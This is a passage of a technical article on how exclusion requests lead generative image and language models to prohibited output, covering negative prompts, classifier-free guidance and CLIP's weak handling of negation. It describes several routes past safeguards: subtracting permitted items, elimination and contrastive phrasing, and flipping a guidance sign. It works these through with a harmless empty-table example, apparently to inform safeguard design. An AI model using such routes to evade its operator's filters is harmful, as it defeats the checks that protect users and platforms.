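# Exclusion and negation as routes to prohibited output from generative models

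## Generators, safeguards and the forms an exclusion can take

Generative AI models produce new text, images, audio or video from patterns they learned in large collections of existing material. Users direct them mostly by typing requests, or prompts, in ordinary language. The law, or the policy of the company that offers a model to the public, forbids some of what the model could make. This forbidden material is called prohibited output, and the checks that keep it from users are called safeguards.

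Safeguards most easily recognise affirmative requests, which name the wanted content directly. An exclusion request states what should be absent, avoided or opposed, and it may contain no word for the content that results. Many exclusion requests are innocent, such as a request for a beach without crowds or a list of mistakes to avoid when baking bread. But the same kind of wording can lead a model to produce content that its operator forbids, sometimes because the user intended it and sometimes by accident.

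### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most image generators of recent years are diffusion models, which learn to clean up noise. During training, developers take an image, add a known amount of random noise, and have a neural network estimate the noise they added. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. Their training objective is to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

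‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the true noise, ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, z_t is the noisy image at step t, and τ(y) is the prompt y after a text encoder turns it into vectors (lists of numbers).

Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler, the routine that generates the image, starts from pure random noise, uses the network's estimate to remove some of the noise, and repeats. Rombach and colleagues cite 25 to 1,000 steps as typical. Because every step requires a full pass through a large network, they ran the process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of on pixels. With eightfold compression along each side, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

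The prompt enters through the text encoder. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on images that lose objects mentioned in the prompt, gives CLIP and T5 as examples of encoders; Stable Diffusion typically uses CLIP, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023). The encoder's vectors reach the image through an operation called cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q comes from the half-finished image, and K and V come from the text; d is the length of the vectors and only keeps the scores in a workable range. The model computes how well each region of the image matches each word of the prompt, then passes information from the words to that region in proportion to the match. When the prompt mentions a cat and a bird, *A-STAR* shows the attention for "cat" gathering where the cat is forming and the attention for "bird" where the bird is.

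Every word of the prompt therefore affects the image through the same mechanism, and the formula has no separate operation for absence. The word "without" can change the image only if the text encoder has already incorporated its meaning into the vectors for the surrounding words, and it may not have done so. A negative prompt avoids this problem by giving the sampler a second text, which classifier-free guidance steers it away from at every step.

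### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Each choice depends on the whole text so far, including the user's request. This process has no mechanism that separates warnings from instructions. The warning "Do not open the oven door in the first twenty minutes" and the instruction "Open the oven door in the first twenty minutes" consist of nearly the same tokens. They differ only in polarity, which is whether a statement affirms or denies its content.

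How a model responds to a request also depends on a stage after its initial training, in which it learns to refuse some requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes how developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones during this stage.

The two families of model now overlap. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (March 2025) announced image generation built into GPT‑4o itself, whereas earlier DALL·E models were separate systems. Such a generator can use a language model's understanding of "no" and "without", which a diffusion model that relies only on a CLIP encoder cannot do. Anyone making a general claim about what "image models" understand therefore has to specify which kind.

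### One request and three safeguards

Suppose a platform offers an image generator and forbids pictures of empty tables. The rule is deliberately silly. Such pictures are harmless, so the example can be worked through in full.

Three safeguards can catch an affirmative request for a prohibited picture. When a user asks for "an empty wooden table", the input filter recognises the forbidden subject and blocks the request before it reaches the model. If the filter misses it, the model may have been trained to decline. If the model complies, the output filter inspects the finished picture and withholds it.

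Real systems follow this outline with local variations. In 2023, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* described a chat model that wrote the prompts for the image generator and refused to write some of them, alongside classifiers that checked the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a longer chain:

- A language model checks the request against policy before it reaches the image generator.
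- A second model, trained to reason about the intent of a prompt, checks all text and images going in. For edits, the safeguards analyse the uploaded image and the prompt together.
- The same monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it.

Engineers call this layering defence in depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover. The 2026 edition's glossary adds the condition that the layers be independent. Exclusion makes this condition harder to meet. If the input filter and the model's refusal training both learned mainly from affirmative requests, both may well miss the same requests phrased as exclusions.

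OpenAI tested its chain with prompts written to produce violating images. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the test, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in a violating image that would have reached the user. The previous system let through 1.64%, but the difference is not statistically significant. The share of prompts the safeguards had to block varied by policy area. Only 10.4% of prompts for sexual content gave a safe image, and the safeguards had to block nearly all the rest, while 90.4% of political prompts gave a safe image. These are good results on a deliberately hard set of prompts, but they provide little evidence about exclusion because OpenAI sorts the prompts by policy area, not by wording.

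### The forms of exclusion request

The most explicit form is the negative prompt, a separate input listing what the image should not contain. Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt* gives the example of the prompt "a pizza" with the negative prompt "pepperoni", which produces pizzas without pepperoni. Midjourney's help page *No* describes that company's version, in which the user lists unwanted things after the main prompt. This has the same effect as giving those words a weight of −0.5. On the imaginary platform, a user would enter "a dining table" as the prompt and "plates, cutlery, food, flowers" as the negative prompt.

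A user can exclude something by putting a negation word in the ordinary prompt, as in "a dining table with nothing on it". Vendors of image generators have long warned against this form. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas prompting best practices* tells users that "a fruit basket with no bananas" will lead the model to include bananas, and Google Cloud cautions that a model may treat "no people" as a request for people. Neither company's advice includes figures on how often this happens.

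Where no negative prompt is available, developers recommend turning the exclusion into a description. Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation best practices* replaces "no cars" with "an empty, deserted street". Black Forest Labs, the developer of the FLUX image models, suggests "a spacious empty room" for a room with no furniture. On the imaginary platform, a filter that looks for the word "empty" will find "an empty table" but miss "a table with nothing on it", although both describe the same picture.

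Users can also exclude something through an image edit, by uploading a photograph and asking the model to take something out. Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the guide to its Gemini image models, invites users to "add, remove, or modify elements". Black Forest Labs treats removal as "an instruction, not a negation". The distinction is sound, because "remove the cat from the sofa" names an action to perform on a cat that is already there, while "no cat" describes a scene by an absence. On the imaginary platform, a user uploads a photograph of a table laid for dinner and asks the model to clear it. The photograph and the words are each acceptable, which is a good reason to check them together.

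The remaining two forms are used with language models. Suppose the platform in the example also runs a chat assistant that is not allowed to explain how to empty a table. In elimination phrasing, the user asks what to avoid so that the answer will list it, as in "What should I avoid if I want my table to look full?" In a contrastive instruction, the user asks for an acceptable item and its unacceptable opposite, as in "Describe a well-laid table, and then the opposite."

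The ways a user can exclude something from an image depend on the product, and some products no longer offer a separate field for negative prompts. FLUX 3 Image has none. Google's *ImagenGenerationConfig interface* records that the Gemini Developer API dropped the field for Imagen versions after imagen-3.0-generate-002, and Google's *Generate images using Imagen* now says that Imagen has been shut down on that API and directs developers to Nano Banana. Midjourney and Amazon's Nova Canvas still document the field. So does Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* for Qwen-Image, a model with downloadable weights, though Diffusers ignores the negative prompt unless guidance is switched on.

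When a generator drops the negative prompt field, users have to write exclusions in ordinary sentences, so the model's handling of negation matters more. Google advises users to describe what they want and not what they don't, yet several of the showcase prompts in its Nano Banana guide contain phrases such as "No text" and "No other text". Presumably the newer models follow at least some negations well enough for Google to display the results.

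### Three ways to prohibited output

An exclusion request can produce prohibited output because the generator follows it correctly. The user names only permitted things, the generator leaves them out, and what remains is forbidden. For example, the imaginary platform prohibits pictures of empty tables but permits plates, cutlery and flowers. If a user asks for a table without these objects, an input filter that looks for forbidden subjects finds none in the list, and the generator produces an empty table. Successfully editing the objects out of a photograph gives the same result.

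Midjourney's moderation tries to catch exclusions that could produce prohibited output. It processes each word after the exclusion command separately and can issue a warning if what remains after the exclusion might be unacceptable. Midjourney explains that someone who wants a historical scene and excludes "modern clothing" may get a warning because the system also interprets the phrase as "no clothing". The filter's approach is sound, but applying it word by word leads to over-refusal, the blocking of an acceptable request.

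A generator can also fail to apply an exclusion. Suppose a platform forbids images of empty tables and a user asks for "a busy restaurant with no empty tables", but the generator puts an empty table in the foreground because the words were in the prompt. A keyword filter would block this request because it names the forbidden thing, even though the user was following the rules. A filter that accounts for the negation would allow the request, and the generator would produce the forbidden image. This kind of failure does harm only when the excluded thing is itself forbidden. If the generator ignores "no plates", it produces a picture of plates, which the platform allows.

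A language model's answer can convey prohibited content as a list of things to avoid. Suppose the chat assistant may not explain how to empty a table. Asked what to avoid if a table is to look full, it might warn against carrying off the plates, folding up the cloth and putting away the candlesticks. Each item is sensible advice to a host, but a reader can reverse the list to get instructions for emptying the table. A contrastive instruction makes this reversal unnecessary, since half of the answer describes the forbidden item directly.

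These differences affect where a safeguard can act. An image of an empty table is the same whether the user asked for it, subtracted everything else or tried to prevent it, so a filter on finished images does not need to interpret the exclusion. A filter on text, however, must classify a warning by whether it contains enough detail to count as instruction, and a careful user may need that same warning.

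## Classifier-free guidance and the negative prompt

A diffusion model can fail to follow parts of its prompt, especially when the prompt is unusual. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance (CFG), which compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. A negative prompt is a small change to the CFG formula, and that formula explains much of what negative prompts can and cannot do.

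### The guidance rule

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) wanted to replace an earlier method in which a separate image classifier steered the sampler towards the right subject. That classifier had to learn from noisy images, so developers could not use a standard one. Ho and Salimans instead trained a single network to estimate noise both with and without a label, by removing the label from a random share of the training examples. Removing it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, while 50% worked worse.

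At each sampling step the network runs twice on the same noisy image. The run with the prompt gives a noise estimate, e_prompt, and the run with an empty prompt gives e_empty. The sampler combines them:

guided prediction = e_empty + w(e_prompt − e_empty)

The bracket holds whatever the prompt changes, and the guidance scale w multiplies it. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the result is simply e_prompt, and larger values go beyond it. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a w that is smaller by one.)

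Their tests used ImageNet class labels, not sentences. On images 128 pixels wide, the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can recognise the images easily, rose from 82 without guidance to 421 at w = 5. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when a set of generated images is more like a set of real ones, improved from 7.27 to 2.43 at w = 1.3 but worsened to 21.53 at w = 5. Strong guidance makes images easier to recognise but less varied. It also produced saturated colours, which are still a problem in heavily guided models.

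### Putting a negative prompt in the empty slot

Ho and Salimans remarked that their rule relies on a negative term, and that such terms might find other uses. Users of open-source image tools soon found one. Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, credit "the community" with discovering that a user can swap the empty prompt for a description of an unwanted image. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, cite a blog post by Max Woolf about Stable Diffusion 2.0. The rule becomes:

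guided prediction = e_neg + w(e_prompt − e_neg) = w·e_prompt − (w − 1)·e_neg

In the right-hand form, the negative prompt appears in the second term, which has a minus sign. That term is zero when guidance is off (w = 1), which is why Hugging Face's Diffusers library then ignores a negative prompt.

*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) reported that all publicly available models relied on some form of negative prompting, although its theory remained understudied. People used it partly because "without a mustache" in an ordinary prompt almost guaranteed a moustache. Many users wrote negative prompts to improve image quality rather than to exclude objects. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives "low resolution" and "bad hands" as examples.

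A toy case shows how hard the rule can push. Suppose a prediction consists of two numbers, one for the table and one for plates. (A real prediction has thousands of numbers, and none of them has so neat a meaning.) The empty prompt gives (1, 1). The prompt "a dining table" gives (2, 1), so it raises the table number and leaves the plates number alone. The negative prompt "plates" gives (1, 3). With w = 7.5:

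- Empty prompt in the slot: (1, 1) + 7.5 × (1, 0) = (8.5, 1)
- "Plates" in the slot: (1, 3) + 7.5 × (1, −2) = (8.5, −12)

The table number is the same in both cases. The plates number falls from 1 to −12, although nothing in the prompt specified a change in it. The prompt and the negative prompt differ by 2 on that number, and the rule multiplies the difference by 7.5 whether or not plates would have appeared. At w = 3 the plates number would be −3, so a user who raises the guidance scale to make the image follow the prompt more closely also strengthens the exclusion.

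The two prompts can also interfere with each other. If the negative prompt is "a table laid with plates" and gives (2, 3), the result is (2, 3) + 7.5 × (0, −2) = (2, −12). Guidance no longer adds a push towards a table, because both prompts contain one. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) explains that methods that simply subtract the negative signal may weaken the match with the prompt before they suppress the unwanted thing. The paper's method subtracts only the part of that signal at right angles to the directions the prompt sets.

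The subtraction works the same way whether the named thing is good or bad. Protective methods such as Safe Latent Diffusion use it to steer away from harmful content. On the imaginary platform, it steers away from plates and cutlery, and so towards the forbidden empty table. It is therefore a mistake to design a safeguard on the assumption that the negative field is harmless because it can only take things away.

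*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses negative prompts to steer a model away from conventional pictures and towards unusual ones. It points out that negative prompting combines two predictions about a half-finished image rather than subtracting words, so the effect of a negative prompt depends on what the network associates with those words at that step of generation.

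### Guidance as a ratio of densities

The guidance rule has an appealing interpretation in terms of probability. A diffusion model's noise estimate indicates, up to sign and scale, the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable. Mathematicians call this direction the score, and it is the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density. Adding logarithms multiplies densities, so a weighted sum of predictions corresponds to a product of densities raised to powers. For guidance with a negative prompt, the result is:

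p(image | prompt)^w / p(image | negative prompt)^(w − 1)

Images score highly if they are probable given the prompt and improbable given the negative prompt. The exponents make this preference strong. If two images fit the prompt equally well but one is twice as probable under the negative prompt, that one gets about one ninetieth of the other's weight at w = 7.5, since 2^6.5 is roughly 90. When the negative prompt is empty, the denominator is the density of images in general, and the formula describes ordinary guidance. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) writes the rule for any reference distribution and treats the empty prompt as the typical choice.

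The interpretation is only a heuristic, mainly because the sampler works on noisy images, and taking the ratio before adding noise gives a different result from taking it afterward. For example, suppose images that match the prompt vary along one dimension with variance 1, images in general vary with variance 4, and w = 2. The ratio p(image | prompt)² / p(image) is then a bell curve with variance 1/(2 − 1/4), or about 0.57. Adding noise of variance 1 gives 1.57, the correct variance at that noise level. But the guidance rule combines densities that are already noisy, with variances 2 and 5, and their ratio has variance 1/(2/2 − 1/5) = 1.25, so the sampler follows the wrong curve at this and every other noisy step.

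*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) attributes an intrinsic bias to this mismatch. It also cites Bradley and Nakkiran, who show that two standard samplers given the same guidance produce different distributions, and that neither matches the one the ratio describes. *What does guidance do?* (2024) recounts earlier arguments for the same conclusion, including a simple Gaussian example in which the failure is provable.

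Ho and Salimans had already raised a separate objection, that the outputs of an unconstrained neural network need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no density behind the guided prediction even at a single instant. Negative guidance has an additional problem because it divides by a probability that can reach zero. As Koulischer and colleagues point out, the result may not sum to one under any rescaling, in which case it is not a probability distribution.

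The ratio is still a good guide to which way guidance pushes the image, but it doesn't reliably predict how large the effect will be. For example, it is weak support for a claim that doubling the guidance scale will halve the number of images containing the excluded thing.

### A NOT operator for diffusion models

While users were experimenting with the empty slot, researchers reached a nearly identical formula from logic. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, wanted to build complex scenes by combining simple descriptions, and they defined two operators, AND and NOT. To combine descriptions with AND, the sampler adds up the changes that each one makes to the unprompted prediction. For NOT, Liu and colleagues divide by the probability that the image shows the unwanted concept, which leads to:

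guided prediction = e_empty + w(e_prompt − e_neg)

This version starts from the empty prompt and uses the negative prompt only in the bracket, so the network runs three times per step. In the toy case it gives (1, 1) + 7.5 × (1, −2) = (8.5, −14). The usual negative prompt gives a plates number of −12 because it starts from e_neg, where that number is 3 instead of 1. The difference hardly matters in practice, and both rules push the plates number far below the model's prediction for any of the prompts.

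Liu and colleagues noticed that negation alone does not specify a picture. A picture that is "not dark" could be bright, but it could also be random noise. They therefore always combine NOT with a positive description that keeps the image realistic. On the imaginary platform, "no plates, no cutlery, no food" could describe a beach, and it describes an empty table only when combined with "a dining table".

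There is less evidence that NOT works than that AND does. Liu and colleagues used only AND in their tests on synthetic scenes with objects at given positions, because negating a position has no clear meaning. They tested NOT on facial attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses, and found their method comparable with the best alternative. These attributes are yes-or-no properties that a classifier can check, and they are much easier to negate than "cluttered" or "festive".

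### When a negative prompt takes effect

Ban and colleagues found that a negative prompt acts unevenly over the course of sampling, even though the formula is the same at every step. They ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and looked at its attention maps, which show where in the image each word has influence. The influence of the word "glasses" settled on a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt.

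The delay occurs because the network makes the two predictions separately, each from the same noisy image but with only one of the prompts. The negative prompt "glasses" doesn't mention a woman, so its attention cannot settle on her face until the ordinary prompt has produced one. Ban and colleagues measured the ratio of the negative word's attention strength to that of the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt, averaging over ten seeds for each of ten pairs of prompts. The ratio peaked around step 5 for nouns and levelled off around step 10 for adjectives such as "rusty", after the object they describe had taken shape.

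Once the negative prompt's attention is on the right object, the negative run predicts that object in the same place as the ordinary run, and the subtraction cancels it. Timing is therefore critical. In one successful case, the attention settled on a potted plant between steps 4 and 7, and the plant disappeared. In a failed case, this didn't happen until step 8, when the object was nearly complete, and the negative prompt changed little more than its details.

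A negative prompt applied too early can create the object it names. Ban and colleagues chose images that contained no glasses, added "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first few steps only, and got glasses in the finished picture, an effect they call reverse activation. In their explanation, subtracting an object that the ordinary prompt does not mention pushes the image into an unnatural region, and the model's knowledge of natural images pulls it back towards the object. The negative prompt counteracts this pull while it is present, but the pull continues after the prompt is removed because successive noise estimates are very similar, with a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% between neighbouring steps. The account is plausible, though the experiment that measured the pull used only five pairs of prompts.

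Ban and colleagues then tried applying the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15 of sampling, rather than throughout. They drew 1,000 prompts from each of six datasets, ran each with five seeds, and had GPT-4V judge the results. It rated the images from the shorter application closer to the originals in about 83% of comparisons. The object disappeared in 54% of cases under one scheme and 63% under the other. The paper's caption and its calculated ratio conflict over which figure belongs to which scheme, but the ratio and the text both imply that applying the negative prompt throughout removed more objects. Either way, the object survived in more than a third of the images, so neither users nor operators of that model could rely on the negative prompt to exclude something.

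### Guidance that fades when it is irrelevant

A constant push away from an unwanted subject is also wrong because the push should be strongest when the image is close to that subject and should vanish when the image is nowhere near it. Ordinary guidance is strongest when the image is far from the goal, which makes sense for a wanted subject. Reversing its sign keeps this pattern, so the sampler can push hard against something that was never going to appear.

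Koulischer and colleagues derived a correction called dynamic negative guidance. They start from a target that is always a proper distribution, the probability of an image multiplied by the probability that it does not show the unwanted concept. The gradient is the familiar subtraction with an extra factor of p/(1 − p), where p is the current probability that the image will show the concept. The factor is about 0.01 when p is 0.01 and rises to 1 when p is 0.5.

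In the toy case, the usual negative prompt amounts to taking the prompted prediction and adding 6.5 times its difference from the negative one, which changes the plates number from 1 to −12. Multiplying 6.5 by the new factor gives the same result at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.01 the plates number becomes 0.87, close to its prompted value of 1.

The value of p is unknown, so Koulischer and colleagues estimate it during sampling. After each step, they compare the new noisy image with the model's predictions for it with and without the negative prompt. If the image is closer to the prediction with the negative prompt, the estimate of p rises; otherwise it falls, often sharply.

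Koulischer and colleagues tested dynamic guidance by removing one class at a time from models trained on small images. On CIFAR10, which contains ten kinds of object and animal, it beat both ordinary negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion for all four classes they report, with less damage to quality and variety at a given level of removal. With Stable Diffusion, they asked for an English breakfast and excluded "an egg". Both dynamic guidance and the ordinary negative prompt removed the egg. When they excluded "the view of a skyline" instead, the ordinary negative prompt still altered the breakfast, while dynamic guidance left it almost unchanged. The Stable Diffusion test covered only five prompts and used no classifier to check whether the excluded objects were gone, as they acknowledge.

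*Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) observes that the factor becomes extremely sensitive as p approaches 1. It is 49 at p = 0.98 and 99 at p = 0.99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the push when the unwanted thing is most likely to appear. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Takagi and Sugiyama, 2026) adds that the error in estimating p has no known bound, and that existing methods of negative guidance do not aim at any explicit distribution, so more computing time cannot make them more accurate.

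Their alternative generates many images at once, trains a small classifier on them during sampling to estimate p, and periodically discards the images that fit the target badly. As the number of images grows, the results converge on the intended distribution. This is a theoretical advance, but generating many images to obtain one takes a lot of computation. The method also improves only accuracy, and it still avoids whatever concept the user supplies, so better negative guidance will more reliably leave out both harmful content and plates.

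### Models that sample in a few steps

Guidance doubles the computation in each step because the network runs twice. Developers reduce this computation through distillation, in which they train a student model to reproduce in one to eight steps what its teacher does in dozens. In one common form, the student learns to output the teacher's guided prediction directly. He, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PP-CFG* that this absorbs the guidance into the student's weights and typically loses both the adjustable scale and the negative prompt. The student runs once per step, with no subtraction and no input for e_neg. Developers can restore the scale by training the student with w as an extra input, but this does not restore the negative prompt. A model may therefore lack a negative prompt field because of how it was made, not because of a decision about safety.

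Ordinary guidance works badly on a model distilled to run in few steps. Guo and Du used a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate a Canadian winter landscape in four steps, with "lake" as the negative prompt. The image still contained a lake, and the trees were garishly oversaturated. With so few steps, the predictions for the two prompts diverge before the subtraction can cancel anything, and the image may be a blend of both prompts.

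Researchers have responded by moving the subtraction inside the network, into the cross-attention that links words to regions of the image. Two earlier methods, NASA and NAG, calculate the result of attention separately for the ordinary and negative prompts and then subtract one from the other at a fixed strength. NAG also limits the size of the result to protect image quality. Guo and Du's method, value sign flip, performs a single calculation on both prompts together:

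softmax(Q(K⁺ ⊕ K⁻)ᵀ/√d) · (V⁺ ⊕ −αV⁻)

The symbol ⊕ joins two lists end to end, the plus and minus signs mark the ordinary and negative prompts, and α sets the strength. The keys K determine which regions match which words. Guo and Du leave the keys unchanged, so a region that is starting to resemble an umbrella still matches the word "umbrella". The values V carry the information sent to each region. Guo and Du reverse the sign of the values for the negative prompt, so the region receives the opposite of the umbrella signal. They compare this to noise-cancelling headphones. A region that only weakly matches the negative prompt receives little of the reversed signal, so the strength adjusts automatically across regions and steps. When they reversed the whole text vector, including the keys, it had almost no effect.

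They tested the method on 200 pairs of prompts in which the negative prompt names an essential part of the subject, such as the wheels of a bicycle. A vision-language model judged whether each image showed the subject, whether the part was missing, and how good the picture looked. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Subject present | Excluded part missing | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 0.990 | 0.195 | 0.968 |
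| NAG | 0.993 | 0.220 | 0.968 |
| CFG on a model with 28 steps | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.956 |
| NAG, retuned for stronger exclusion | 0.975 | 0.320 | 0.901 |
| NASA | 0.970 | 0.380 | 0.867 |
| Value sign flip, quality setting | 0.980 | 0.420 | 0.986 |
| Value sign flip, strong setting | 0.870 | 0.545 | 0.952 |

The row for no guidance is well above zero partly because some of the ordinary prompts contain words such as "empty" that imply the absence. The conventional negative prompt adds only about ten percentage points to that, so it is a weak tool when the excluded thing is part of the subject. Value sign flip does better, but its strong setting degrades the subject somewhat. Guo and Du built the benchmark and had to reconstruct NASA without its original code, but their method also came first in a small check with human labels. In the same comparison, GPT-4o, whose image generation is built into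 a language model, scored 0.705 for leaving the part out, so models with no negative field can be better at exclusion than models designed around one.

He and colleagues instead teach the student to handle negative prompts during distillation. Their design keeps the prompt and negative prompt separate, subtracts the negative prompt's effect on the image inside the network, and needs only one pass through the main network per step. They tested it on 1,000 matched cases for images and video, each pairing a prompt that includes an element with a negative prompt that names it. The students removed the named element more often than the slower teachers they were distilled from.

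A fast model's lack of a negative prompt field is not reliable protection, because other people can add one if the model's weights are public. Value sign flip does this without retraining, and Guo and Du learned after finishing their work that a community project had independently developed a similar method.

### The same arithmetic on a language model's token scores

Sanchez and colleagues applied the guidance rule to the scores by which a language model chooses its next token. The model scores every candidate twice, once with the user's prompt in front of the text and once without it:

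guided score = s_empty + w(s_prompt − s_empty)

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so the ratio of densities becomes a ratio of token probabilities. In a vocabulary of three words, for example, the probabilities might be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 with the prompt and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 without it. The prompt makes the first word four times as likely and does not affect the second. At w = 1.5 the guided probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, are about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The first two words were equally likely with the prompt alone, but guidance makes the first about twice as likely as the second because the prompt had raised only the first word's probability.

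The method is simpler for text than for images because a language model can make predictions without a prompt if the beginning of the text is omitted, whereas an image model needs special training to do so. The ratio is also exact for a single token, since the probabilities can always be rescaled. Over a whole answer it is again an approximation, because the rescaling happens one token at a time. The technique remains in use. *Cola2* (2026) applies the same linear rule to token scores in a text generator that also contains a diffusion model.

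Sanchez and colleagues tested classifier-free guidance on language models that are now well out of date. With guidance, LLaMA-7B scored 81% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, ahead of the far larger PaLM-540B at 77.9%. On programming problems, a guidance strength of 1.5 or less generally raised the share of problems a model solved on its first attempt, while stronger guidance tended to lower it. As with images, guidance made output more faithful to the prompt but less varied, and a model often never solved problems that it had solved only occasionally without guidance.

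Sanchez and colleagues also tried a negative prompt with a chatbot. A chatbot's operator usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. The researchers used the default system prompt as the negative and an edited version, such as one asking for a sad response, as the positive. The two texts were nearly the same, so the subtraction cancelled what they shared and amplified the request for sadness. In a blind comparison with 611 votes, people judged that the guided answer at w = 3 followed the system prompt better in 75% of cases, and the answers remained just as relevant to the user's question. Relevance began to decline at w = 4 and above.

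Contrastive decoding is similar to guidance, but it compares two models' scores on the same text instead of one model's scores on two texts. It favours tokens that the stronger model scores much higher than the reference model does. The reference model is usually smaller and weaker.

All of these methods need access to the token scores, which a person typing into a chat window does not have. If that person types "Don't be cheerful", the words become part of the prompt, and nothing is subtracted from the scores. Sanchez and colleagues warn that guidance might be misused and say that they did not test it together with attempts to override a model's safety training. Anyone who controls the sampler can reverse a contrast built for safety by changing the sign of a single coefficient. Takagi and Sugiyama's notation shows this for images, where the sign determines whether generation moves away from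 a concept or towards it.

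## Negation words inside image prompts

AWS says its image model Nova Canvas cannot interpret commands, so users should write a prompt as if it were a caption and leave out "no", "not" and "without". It warns that a request for "a fruit basket with no bananas" will produce bananas, and advises users to enter "bananas" as the negative prompt instead.

*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* measures this effect in FLUX-dev, an open model from Black Forest Labs. The researchers collected 200 prompts to which the model usually adds something unrequested, such as a bathtub in "a bathroom". When the prompt didn't mention the extra object, 14.4% of images lacked it. Adding "without" and the object's name to the prompt lowered that share to 3.9%, while naming the object in a conventional negative prompt raised it to 71.1%. In the faster FLUX-schnell,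 adding "without" lowered the share from 24.5% to 4.1%. A vision-language model judged the images and agreed with human annotators on 91% of a sample. All 200 cases involve objects that FLUX-dev tends to draw unprompted, so they are weak evidence about excluding things that a scene would not normally contain.

### Captions rarely mention what is missing

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and captions usually describe what a picture shows. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public set of captioned pictures that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. Only 2.91 million of its 414 million captions, or 0.70%, contained a negation word, and often the word didn't refer to anything absent from the picture. One caption, for example, was about a technique for cooking ribs with which the reader "will NOT fail". A network trained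 on this data sees many examples that link the word "bananas" to pictures of bananas, but very few that show how "no" changes what a picture contains.

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Training adjusts them to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. The nouns in a caption are usually enough for this. If only one picture in a batch shows a fruit basket, a model can match it to its caption from the words "fruit basket" alone.

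Park and colleagues tested the result on portraits. For each of 40 attributes, such as glasses, they gave CLIP one caption that affirmed the attribute and one that denied it. CLIP chose the correct caption 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On ImageNet, a standard image recognition test with 1,000 categories, the same model identifies the right category 73.4% of the time.

### What the text encoder does with "no"

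Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built a larger test, NegBench, with 79,000 examples drawn from photographs, videos and medical scans. In one task, a model chooses among four captions that differ in what they affirm or deny. The best of five CLIP models scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption affirmed an object, but only 3% of the time, far below chance, when it denied one. A possible explanation is that "not" barely affects the caption's vector. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and no dog. The correct caption is "This image does not include a dog", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not include a cat". The wrong caption would then be the better match, because it mentions the animal in the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues found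 that most models did often choose captions that denied an object in plain view.

They also compared the vectors directly, using 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each object. CLIP's vectors for the two kinds of caption overlapped. ConCLIP, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned for negation, separated the two kinds but gave nearly the same vector to every negated caption, so "no dog" and "no flowers" were hard to tell apart. A text-only encoder, Sentence Transformer, separated the captions both by object and by whether they were negated. Making CLIP about seven times larger did not improve its scores.

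Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined the same problem in *Do not think about pink elephant!* using arithmetic on CLIP's vectors. If "not" worked like subtraction, the vector for "joy not apple" would resemble the vector for "joy" minus the vector for "apple". Phrases of this form had an average cosine similarity of 0.27 to the difference between the two word vectors and 0.79 to their sum. Adding the vector for "not" to the sum raised the similarity to 0.86. The phrase therefore behaves much like an unordered collection of its words, including "not".

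Hwang and colleagues partly blame the architecture, because attention combines words by weighted averaging, which cannot subtract. The Sentence Transformer encoder also uses attention, so its result counts against this explanation, and training data is the more convincing cause.

Parts of the generator other than the encoder may also handle negation poorly. A CLIP benchmark tests one summary vector per caption, whereas an image generator receives a vector for every token and may have a second encoder. The image network learned from captions that seldom mention absences, so even a perfect representation of "no bananas" would be an unusual input for it.

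### Paired prompts and the sensitivity index

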